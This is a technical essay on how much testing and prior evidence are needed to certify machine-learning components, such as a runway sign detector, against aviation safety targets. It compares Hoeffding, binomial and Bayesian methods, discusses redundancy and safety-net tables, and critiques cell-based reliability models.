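Pai's calculation of sample size concerns single images. He wants the miss rate measured in testing to lie within 0.012 of the true rate, which is half the distance between the required 0.1 and the limiting 0.124. He accepts a probability of 0.001 that an unlucky test set will be further off. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent observations, then gives the number of images n. With ε for the tolerance and δ for the accepted probability, it is

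```
n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 7.601 / 0.000288, so n = 26,393
```

Pai chooses δ in proportion to the safety objective's order of magnitude. But the objective limits how often the system misses a sign, while δ is the risk that the test gives engineers a wrong result. With the more common δ of 0.05, testing to the same tolerance would take about 12,800 images.

To verify the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, engineers can use the exact binomial method, which suits records of successes and failures. If the true miss rate were exactly at the limit, the probability of n encounters without a miss would be 0.9998ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% at n = 14,978, so about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss show at 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit. The hardware rule, three divided by the operating hours, gives nearly the same answer when encounters replace hours. If the detector misses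 one sign, the engineers need about 23,700 encounters in total.

Hoeffding's inequality would demand far more. Only a miss rate above the limit matters here, so the one-sided version applies:

```
n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.0002²) ≈ 37.4 million
```

That is about 2,500 times the exact figure for the same claim at the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any observations between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a detector that misses half of all signs. In 15,000 encounters, that detector's number of misses would typically differ from its average by about 61. A detector at the limit would average 3 misses, with a typical difference of only 1.7, and the exact method takes this smaller variation into account.

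The gap between the two methods widens as the target becomes stricter. For a limit p, the exact method requires about 3/p encounters and Hoeffding's inequality about 1.5/p², so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many encounters with the exact method and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's. The choice of method matters much less for common errors. At a per-image miss rate near 10%, the normal approximation that Pai mentions as an alternative would reduce his 26,393 images to about 6,800. Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent observations, so its larger sample sizes do not protect against correlated data.

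*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) also uses Hoeffding's inequality in its proposal to certify AI systems by statistical testing. Under this proposal, which is modelled on aviation, an authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a test would then compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The test adds small random disturbances to an input and estimates how often they would lead to a wrong answer. An extended version averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average.

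The resulting figure is not the failure probability that a fault tree needs, because the extended test starts only from inputs that the network already classifies correctly. It therefore leaves out signs that the detector misses even without a disturbance. Levy and Perl report that the basic test came within 1% of exact results for small collision-avoidance networks. If that means one percentage point, the possible error is 50 times the sign detector's limit.

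Counting missed signs in silent running avoids both problems and is feasible. The fleet of 100 aircraft imagined earlier encounters 600 signs a day. If the encounters were independent, it would collect the 15,000 in 25 days, whereas the 37.4 million required by Hoeffding's bound would take 171 years.

A good detector may still fail such a test. Suppose that its true miss rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, four times better than the limit. It would get through 15,000 encounters without a miss only 47% of the time. A longer test that permits a few misses is fairer to the detector and just as strict about the limit:

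| Misses permitted | Encounters needed | Days for the fleet | Chance that this detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 25 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 40 | 67% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 65 | 87% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 142 | over 99% |

The engineers have to choose a row before the test starts. If they plan for no misses, see one, and then extend the test to 23,700 encounters, a detector exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again.

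## The case that operating hours cannot reach the strictest targets

A hundred aircraft running the sign detector silently could show in 25 days that it meets its limit, provided that it misses no signs and the encounters are independent. The test is this short because a missing alert is only a minor failure. Each step up in severity from there makes the limit a hundred times stricter and the test a hundred times longer.

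The table shows the number of failure-free hours needed to support each limit at 95% confidence. The last column assumes a fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 0.2 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 20 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 2,000 |

An airline could gather the evidence for a major failure condition in a few months. Gathering it for a hazardous condition would take most of an aircraft type's working life, and gathering it for a catastrophic one is not feasible.

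### Why faster testing does not help

Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They accept, as Pai does, that software can have a failure probability, but argue that nobody can measure one as small as the strictest targets require. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour mission, ten copies on test would run for about 114,000 years on average before the first failure, and 10,000 copies would run for about 114 years.

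They then consider two possible shortcuts, the first of which is to extrapolate from the repair of earlier bugs. In an experiment on six programs, researchers had removed bugs one at a time and recorded the failure probability after each repair. For one program, it fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a classifier, because retraining can make previously correct answers wrong.

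The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli concede that this could work for a system that receives few inputs and handles each one quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. They do not pursue this case because a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second.

The sign detector, however, meets only about two signs per flight, so it seems to be the kind of slow system they had in mind. If its failure were catastrophic, dividing the budget as before would give a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sign, which would take 15 billion encounters to support. At a tenth of a second each, a thousand computers could process them in 17 days, but the fleet of 100 aircraft would need 68,000 years to film them. The bottleneck for a classifier is collecting new images with known answers, not computing time.

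Simulated images would remove that bottleneck but introduce a different doubt. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible since the early 1990s. Any doubt about the test equipment, or about the reference used to decide which answers are right, then limits how strong a claim the tests can support.

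### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini had put the problem another way in an earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that if a system has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the odds that it will run for another t hours without failing are only about even.

The result comes from Bayesian reasoning. If every failure rate λ is equally plausible at the outset, then after t failure-free hours the probability density of λ is t × e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over that density gives

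```
P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫ e^(−λs) × t × e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s)
```

When s equals t, this is 50%. The figure depends on the starting assumption, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express near-ignorance, gives 71%. Both are far below the confidence that a strict target requires.

Suppose a developer has a million failure-free hours and wants to equip 500 aircraft for 30 years, a total of 45 million hours. Based on that record alone, the chance that the fleet has no failures in that time is 1/46, or about 2%, and the chance that the true rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour is 0.1%. These figures are consistent with the 95% upper bound. Under the same starting assumption, the rate is below three per million hours with 95% probability, but a rate of that size would still produce many failures in 45 million hours.

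Nobody starts with so little knowledge of the system. Stronger prior evidence is the obvious way around the limit, but the confidence then comes from that evidence, not from the operating hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reject the common use of the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can support a software failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They never set a fixed limit, and they call it absurd to apply one to every system, because how much can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence someone can collect.

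### A fleet in service before approval

The 20 years of flying in the table that would support the limit for hazardous failures have to come from a fleet that uses the system, but the regulator wants the evidence before any aircraft may use it. If the regulator lets the fleet fly first, the early passengers bear the risk that the assessment was wrong.

That risk may be much larger than the number in the assessment. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have one of 10⁻². Someone who boards a new type without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the bad types. After 1,000 strictly monitored flights without surprises, the risk would fall to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, because a bad type would almost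 certainly have had an accident by then. If the bad types had an accident probability of 10⁻⁴ instead, 1,000 such flights would hardly reduce the risk.

Silent running can supply those first flights at no added risk, so it removes the circularity wherever the required number of encounters is manageable. It does so completely for the sign alert. If the system braked by itself, verifying the stricter limit for a major failure would take 1.5 million encounters, which is nearly seven years for 100 aircraft but only 250 days for 1,000. Verifying the limit for a hazardous failure would take 150 million encounters, or 68 years even for 1,000 aircraft.

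The model also has to stay the same throughout, since a retrained model starts without an operating record. Engineers can run the retrained model on the stored images, but any images used for the retraining would not provide a fair test.

Silent running also works less well for a system that would control the aircraft. A detector that only raises alerts receives the same images in silent running as it would in use, at least until its first alert. Software that steers the aircraft along the taxiway would bring it to positions and angles that the pilot never does. The silent record contains only images from the pilot's route, so it may omit those on which the software would make errors.

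### Service history in DO-178C

Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a developer can ask for certification credit based on operating experience, or "product service history", for software already in use. The usual case is an older or commercial program that lacks some of the development records required for its new role.

The developer has to know exactly which version ran and what changed during the period. The earlier use and its environment must be close enough to the new one, and someone must have reliably recorded the operating time and problem reports. The developer also has to analyse the problems and explain why the total experience is sufficient. The standard sets no minimum number of hours. Whether the experience is sufficient depends on the software's assurance level and on which missing evidence the history is supposed to replace.

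This credit replaces part of the evidence that engineers developed the software with the required rigour. The result is still an assurance level, not a failure rate that engineers could enter in the fault tree. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the program's structure or the rate at which engineers find defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The general industrial standard IEC 61508, by contrast, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

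Credit for product service history would therefore be of limited use for the sign detector, even if a regulator granted it. Pai expects regulators to ask for a number as well as a level, and this credit counts only towards the level. Developers who retrain a classifier every year would also find it hard to meet the condition about changes.

Littlewood and Strigini report that others have used their argument to defend this arrangement, reasoning that because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the aviation standards are right not to ask for a demonstration. They disagree because they think that if a probabilistic argument shows little ground for confidence in a system before it enters service, the regulator and the public are better off knowing it.

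### Starting with milder targets

One reply is that nobody has to begin with the strictest targets. Butler and Finelli place the infeasible region below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the sign alert, at 10⁻³, is far above that. Littlewood and Strigini also mention setting less stringent requirements at the start of a system's life, but they see this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers cannot settle by claiming more than the evidence supports.

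Regulators are starting with less critical functions. EASA excludes levels A and B, and *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a similar approach in the United States. The FAA took as an early case a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes every decision, so that they could work out what evidence a network needs without putting flights at much risk.

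Experience with a mild application could later justify a stricter one, but only up to a point. If 5,000 aircraft used the sign alert for 20 years and each passed six signs a day, they would pass 219 million signs in total. If the alert missed none, that record would support a limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per sign, slightly stricter than the 2 × 10⁻⁸ allowed for a hazardous failure. This would require the same model for all 20 years, conditions that still hold for the new use, and a way to notice every miss. The same fleet would need almost 1,400 years to support the limit for a catastrophic failure.

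The reply holds for minor and major failures and might hold for hazardous ones. But engineers can't simply choose a milder target. The sign alert has one because it only backs up the pilot, a role that doesn't exist in a fully autonomous aircraft.

### Adding a second channel

Engineers could also combine classifiers under an AND gate, as they do with hardware. Suppose two different detectors look for the sign and the crew gets an alert if either one detects it. If each misses 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs and the misses are independent, both miss the same sign with probability 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is 50 times lower than the major limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶. A test of 15,000 encounters, rather than 1.5 million, would then seem to be enough to show that the pair meets the limit.

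The argument depends on failures being independent, and for software the evidence is against this. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program, written separately to the same specification, and ran them on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later reached the same conclusion in their own experiments.

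Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 why this should happen even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly developed version fails on input x, and let p be its average over all inputs. Two versions developed separately then fail together with probability

```
P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)
```

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the probability that both versions fail is greater than p², because when one fails, the input is more likely to be hard, and so the other is more likely to fail too.

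In the invented figures for airline A, the miss rate was 40 times higher in low sun than in clear conditions. If two such detectors fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss a sign with probability 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, nearly six times the product of their overall miss rates. Low sun accounts for nine-tenths of that probability, though only 5% of encounters happen in it.

The system would still be well within the limit for major failure conditions. But three kinds of weather describe only roughly how hard a sign is to detect. In the extreme case, both detectors always miss the same one of the airline's 5,000 signs and never miss any other. They then fail together with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, and adding the second detector does not reduce the chance of missing a sign.

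Testing which case applies would take as many encounters as testing the whole system directly. The pair meets the major limit if the second detector misses no more than 1% of the signs that the first one misses. To show this at 95% confidence, the engineers need about 300 signs that the first detector missed and the second one caught. The first detector misses one sign in 5,000, so collecting them takes about 1.5 million encounters.

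Butler and Finelli point out that if a joint failure of two versions is fatal to the system, its probability must not exceed the limit set for the system, so measuring one is as hard as measuring the other. In their example, three versions vote once a second and each fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the system fails with probability 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to 10⁻². A long test without joint failures doesn't determine the probability, because two versions that fail together once in ten million hours will most likely show no joint failures in a century of testing.

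*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that two dissimilar level D sign-reading networks and a monitor can together meet level C. Different people developed the two networks, using different network designs and programming languages. One network learnt from images made with the FlightGear simulator and the other from images made with X-Plane. These measures make shared programming and data errors less likely, but they do little about difficult scenes. If the sun shines straight into the aircraft's forward-facing camera, neither network gets much usable information.

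The monitor compares the two networks' answers and withholds the output if they disagree. This protects the crew from false reports but makes missed alerts more likely, since a miss by either network is enough to withhold the alert. Two detectors that each miss 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs would together miss up to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Alerting when either network detects a sign would reduce the misses but let through the false alarms of both. A second channel reduces one kind of error but increases the other, unless it is good enough to reduce both.

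It is also unclear how much credit a regulator would give for using two dissimilar channels. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not accept a lower assurance level for a machine-learning component merely because it is part of a larger system. An argument based on dissimilar channels relies on more than that, so the rule may not exclude it, but an applicant can't count on being allowed a lower level. Even if two level D networks were accepted as together meeting level C, that would not establish a failure probability.

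A second channel of a different kind is more promising. For example, an aircraft could compare its satellite position with an airport map that marks the closed areas. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other. This covariance could be close to zero, because low sun does not affect the map and an outdated map does not affect the camera. Engineers would have to argue this from how the two channels work, as they do for hardware, because the encounters alone can't show it at the strictest levels.

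### Correcting the network with a table

Some functions allow a stronger remedy that removes the network's errors altogether. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. A large precomputed table contains the right advice for every situation. Such tables are too big for current avionics. Even a much reduced version needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. A neural network can store nearly the same information in far less space, but with some mistakes.

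The safety net is a second, smaller table of the entries that the network gets wrong, which the engineers find by running the trained network on every entry in the original table. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. The networks for turns were right on 99.65% of entries and those for climbs and descents on 97.77%. With the safety net, both systems match the original table on every entry, and they take up about 5 and 223 megabytes respectively.

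The engineers have checked every one of these entries instead of a sample, so there is no error rate left to estimate and no need for operating hours. The infeasibility argument therefore does not apply to these entries. Even a poor network would give the right answers, though it would need a larger table of corrections.

The guarantee covers only the listed situations. A real encounter falls between them, and the system rounds it to the nearest one. The original method interpolates instead. Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for the values in between to future work. Their systems are also much smaller than real ones. The system for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, and each of its 40 parts has about 54,000 entries, compared with about 1.2 billion in the full specification. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table's advice is good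 or that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.

Engineers can't use this method for the sign detector because it has too many possible inputs. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. A more fundamental problem is that there is no table of correct answers for camera images, and the network would be unnecessary if there were. The collision-avoidance engineers had such a table before they trained anything.

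## The case for combining operating data with other evidence

Before a sign detector starts silent running, its developers have tested it on images it did not learn from, checked whether its answers change when those images are altered, and perhaps flown an earlier version. The calculation that gives the requirement of 15,000 encounters without a miss leaves out this evidence. If the developers could count it, they would need less operating data.

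### Updating a failure probability

Bayesian inference offers a way to do this. The engineers describe their beliefs about the unknown miss probability p with a probability distribution, the prior, and the data turn it into a new distribution, the posterior. If encounters are independent and all have the same miss probability, the simplest prior is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. With r misses in n encounters, and with ∝ for "proportional to", the update is

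```
prior      ∝ p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)
data       ∝ p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r)
posterior  ∝ p^(a+r−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−r−1)

posterior mean = (a + r) / (a + b + n)
```

The posterior is another beta distribution, with the misses added to *a* and the detections added to *b*. The prior therefore carries about as much weight as *a* + *b* earlier encounters with *a* misses, as the supplier's tests did in NIST's hardware example. The posterior mean is the probability that the detector misses the next sign, which is the figure required for a fault tree.

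Setting a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally plausible. After 15,000 encounters without a miss, the posterior mean is 1/15,002, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, a third of the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Other priors give other answers:

| Prior | a | b | Posterior mean | Probability that the detector meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 95% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 98.6% |
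| Earlier version missed 2 signs in 2,000 | 2 | 1,998 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 85% |
| Simulation produced 1 miss in 50,000 | 1 | 49,999 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | over 99.99% |

Every row uses the same data, but the highest mean is almost eight times the lowest. In the last row, the probability of meeting the limit is above 99.99% under the prior alone, so a clean record barely raises it. The conclusion then depends on whether a simulated encounter should count as much as a real one.

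### The least favourable prior

Few engineers could justify a complete prior distribution. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a method, called conservative Bayesian inference, that needs only one statement from an expert, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result.

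The idea grew out of the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence for the reactor's protection software supported the required 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Bishop and colleagues recall that people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as true.

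On prior belief alone, that argument almost never works. Let y be the value in the expert's statement and x the remaining doubt. The least favourable prior puts all of the confidence exactly at y and all of the doubt at 1, a system that always fails:

```
worst-case mean = (1 − x) × y + x
```

To get from a belief about 10⁻⁴ to a mean of 10⁻³, the experts would need 99.91% confidence.

Even a short record of success changes this a great deal, because a system that always fails cannot handle a single demand. The least favourable prior now puts the doubt at some intermediate value z, high enough to raise the mean but low enough that the system could have come through n demands without failing. The worst-case mean is the largest value, over all z, of

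```
(1 − x) × y × (1 − y)^n + x × z × (1 − z)^n
───────────────────────────────────────────
     (1 − x) × (1 − y)^n + x × (1 − z)^n
```

For 90% confidence, this comes to about y + 0.039/n once n reaches a few dozen. With y at 10⁻⁴, the results compare with those of the uniform prior as follows:

| Demands without failure | Worst-case mean | Mean with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
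| 45 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻² |
| 400 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 5,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15,000 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the Sizewell experts had been 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand was no higher than 10⁻⁴, about 45 successful demands would have justified a mean probability of 10⁻³. For the sign detector, the same belief brings the mean down to the limit after 400 encounters instead of 5,000.

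The saving is smaller if the regulator wants 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit. The least favourable prior then puts the doubt just above 2 × 10⁻⁴, where a clean record reduces it least, and the test takes about 7,500 encounters, still only half of the original 15,000. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress the general point that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular set of observations.

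They also measured how much a conventional prior can affect the amount of testing required. They compared the uniform prior with the least favourable prior that places the same amount of belief below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Showing with about 99% probability that some software would handle its next 46 demands required 4,602 demands without a failure under the uniform prior and 46,861 under the least favourable one. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which people usually choose for convenience. If the software failed once, the totals rose to 9,229 and 52,320.

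Those totals include the failure and are not adjusted for the repair of the fault. Salako and Muhammad note that this is more conservative than starting a new record after the repair. For a classifier it may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that retraining did not make the classifier worse.

### Believing that the component never fails

As the last row of the worst-case table shows, the worst-case mean never drops below 10⁻⁴, however long the record grows, because the expert has said nothing about how belief is spread below that value. That is low enough for the sign alert. If the system braked by itself, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻⁶, and no amount of silent running would reach it from this starting belief. The expert would have to state a belief about some value below 2 × 10⁻⁶, and people judge such small probabilities badly.

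Bishop and colleagues offer another way past the floor, which is to believe that the component may have no faults at all. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the miss probability is exactly zero and say nothing about the other 10%. The worst-case mean is then the largest value, over all z, of

```
0.1 × z × (1 − z)^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − z)^n)
```

After 15,000 encounters without a miss, the mean miss rate under the least favourable prior is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, about 25 times lower than with the uniform prior. The least favourable prior places the remaining 10% of the probability on a rate of one miss in roughly 14,400 encounters, which would have had a 35% chance of producing no misses so far. Bringing the mean down to 2 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 20,000 clean encounters in total, compared with 500,000 under the uniform prior.

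For some software the belief is reasonable. If a program does one simple thing, has a simple design, and comes with a partial proof of correctness, its assessors can say that the programmers may have got it completely right. Bishop and colleagues contrast this with the claim that a system too complex to be correct will still fail very rarely. They think real experts would find the first claim easier to make.

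A sign detector is one of the complex systems. Its developers have a list of test images that it got wrong, and Pai's requirement allows it to miss one image in ten. Combining 12 images makes a missed sign rare, but the probability would be zero only if no mixture of rain, glare, dirt and viewing angle at any airport could ever cause seven misses in one approach, and nobody has evidence for that. It would be reasonable to believe that the probability of failure is zero for the collision-avoidance networks with a table of corrections, but only in the situations listed in the table.

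A single miss would also overturn this belief by proving that the detector is imperfect. All of the probability would then shift to the 10% that the engineers gave to an imperfect detector, whose quality they left unspecified. Salako and Muhammad explain that the least favourable prior assigns this 10% to a detector that almost always fails, and that no later run of successes can restore confidence in the detector. To avoid this, the engineers must say beforehand how good they think an imperfect detector would be.

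### Estimating failures cell by cell

Assessors of a classifier therefore need a defensible belief about a small failure probability above zero. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) faced the same need with autonomous vehicles, for which road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They applied conservative Bayesian inference and showed the advantages of including knowledge from before the road tests. Some of these researchers later conceded that such work had not shown where to obtain this knowledge. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a source.

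Their reliability assessment model divides all possible inputs into cells and adds up the risk from each:

```
P(misclassification) = Σ (share of inputs in cell i) × (error probability in cell i)
```

The earlier calculation for airline A had this form, with clear weather, rain and low sun as three very large cells. Zhao and colleagues use far smaller cells. Their worked example, from a Siemens challenge, is a network that sorts points in a square into two classes, which could represent red and green traffic lights.

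The engineers begin by choosing cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. This relies on the observation that, in real image collections, images with different correct labels always lie at least some minimum distance apart. In the example, the estimated distance allowed cells with sides of 0.004, so the square contained 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The next step is to estimate how often inputs fall into each cell. Kernel density estimation does this by replacing each recorded point with a smooth hill and adding the hills together. A cell's estimated share of inputs is the height of the resulting surface at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area. This step doesn't need labelled recordings, so data from silent running would suit it well.

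A robustness check estimates the error probability in a cell by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting how often the network departs from the correct answer. The check uses the correct answer because robustness alone, meaning that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged, is no evidence of reliability. For example, a network that answers "dog" to every input is perfectly robust. Using the correct answer also catches inputs that the network gets wrong without any disturbance, which Levy and Perl's test leaves out.

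The correct answer for a cell comes from any labelled recording inside it. If a cell contains recordings from both classes, the model counts every answer there as wrong. If it contains no recordings, the model treats the network's majority answer to random inputs as correct.

Finally, the engineers multiply the two estimates for each cell, sum the products, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound on the total.

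### What the case studies found

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on three sets of points and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). These are their 2021 results:

| Data | Error on test set | Model's estimate | Cells checked | Seconds per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, worked example | 1.8% | 0.49% | 62,500 | 0.04 |
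| Points, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% | 62,500 | 0.03 |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 250,000 | 0.04 |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 3.7% | 170,000 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23% | 23,000 | 6.74 |

For the sets of points, the estimates are lower than the test errors. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness, but that explanation is not convincing. The model assumes that the recorded data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error directly estimates the same probability, and the two figures should differ only by chance. For the sparse data, however, they differ by a factor of almost ten.

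The majority vote is a likely cause. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the vote treats that answer as correct and the cell's error probability becomes zero. Sparse data leave many cells empty, and the gap is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label those regions. The smoothing may also contribute. In the worked example, each hill has a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, which could move weight away from where errors cluster.

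The estimates for the images are higher than the test errors because the check also counts mistakes on disturbed copies. This makes them more realistic only if a camera in service sometimes produces such disturbances.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to robots. One network looked for six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, from a simulated underwater vehicle, and another recognised five traffic signs from a real wheeled robot. The study compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images to make a network more robust. Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification probability for the underwater vehicle. For the wheeled robot, it cut average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about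 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that so large a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. A test of robustness alone would have favoured the adversarially trained network.

### Too many cells

Images need far more cells than points in a square do. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even splitting each pixel's range in half would produce about 10³⁰¹⁰ cells, nearly all containing meaningless noise.

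Zhao, Dong and their colleagues reply that a few features determine what an image shows. They therefore train a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST and the underwater images, and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate in that smaller space how often different inputs occur. The robustness checks still use full images, so engineers can check only a selection of cells.

In the 2021 study, the selected cells were the most common ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking cells until they cover, say, 99% of inputs, then assuming either that the network always fails in the rest or that it does about as well there as in the checked cells. Neither assumption works for a strict target. Suppose the limit on the probability of missing a sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. If the detector is assumed to fail in the unchecked 1% of encounters, the estimate will be at least 50 times the limit.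 To meet the limit under that assumption, the checked cells would have to cover more than 99.98% of encounters. Assuming average performance in the unchecked cells would greatly underestimate the failure rate of a detector that performs worse in rare conditions such as low sun.

Dong and colleagues instead check a random sample of recorded images and give more weight to those from common conditions. Rare cells still count, but the method seems to count common conditions twice, since they already appear more often in the sample. With one cell for each kind of weather at airline A, it would reduce the weight of low sun from 5% to 0.4% and give an estimated miss rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ when the true rate is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. A plain average over the sample would be right if the recordings follow the operational profile.

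Choosing the size of the cells is also difficult. Large cells may contain inputs with different correct answers, but smaller cells create more work. Engineers can only estimate the safe size from the images they have, and a new image may show that the estimate was too large. Dong and colleagues propose monitoring the estimate during operation and redrawing the cells if it changes.

Small cells also limit what the robustness check can reveal. Moving from noon to dusk changes almost every pixel by more than the width of a cell, so a network can be robust inside every daylight cell and still miss signs at dusk. The calculation would include dusk cells only if the data included recordings from dusk. Dong and colleagues assume all inputs within a cell are equally likely, and say a better model would follow natural variations such as lighting.

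### The cost of the checks

At the speeds in the table, checking the cells took about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. These times are modest, and using more computers would shorten them because the cells don't depend on one another.

Rare errors take more samples to measure. If the network fails on one input in a million within a cell, random sampling needs millions of inputs to estimate that rate. Multilevel splitting reduces the number by breaking the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each step has a probability of one tenth, six steps reach one in a million, and engineers need only enough samples to estimate the probability of each step. Dong and colleagues used this technique for the images. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no input in a small region causes an error, which lets engineers count that part of the cell as safe. Engineers can add improvements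 in these methods to the model without changing the rest of the process.

### Turning the estimate into a prior

Even a good estimate of this kind does not directly provide a prior for the sign detector, because the model gives the probability of an error on one image, while the detector's limit applies to whole signs. A prior for whole signs would require each cell to contain complete approaches to a sign, which would increase the number of cells even further.

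The prior also needs a measure of uncertainty, because this determines how easily new data can correct it. For the worked example with points, Zhao and colleagues report an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. These figures are inconsistent, because their formula gives a bound of about 0.0088 with that variance. The published bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

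The beta prior built from the estimate is very different depending on whether 0.000004 is the variance or the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the prior is equivalent to about 6 errors in 1,200 inputs, and a few thousand new observations would outweigh it. If it is the standard deviation, the prior is equivalent to about 1.5 million errors in 300 million inputs. The test error of 1.8% suggests that the estimate may be well below the true error rate, but with a prior that strong, even a million new inputs with 18,000 errors would barely raise the estimate.

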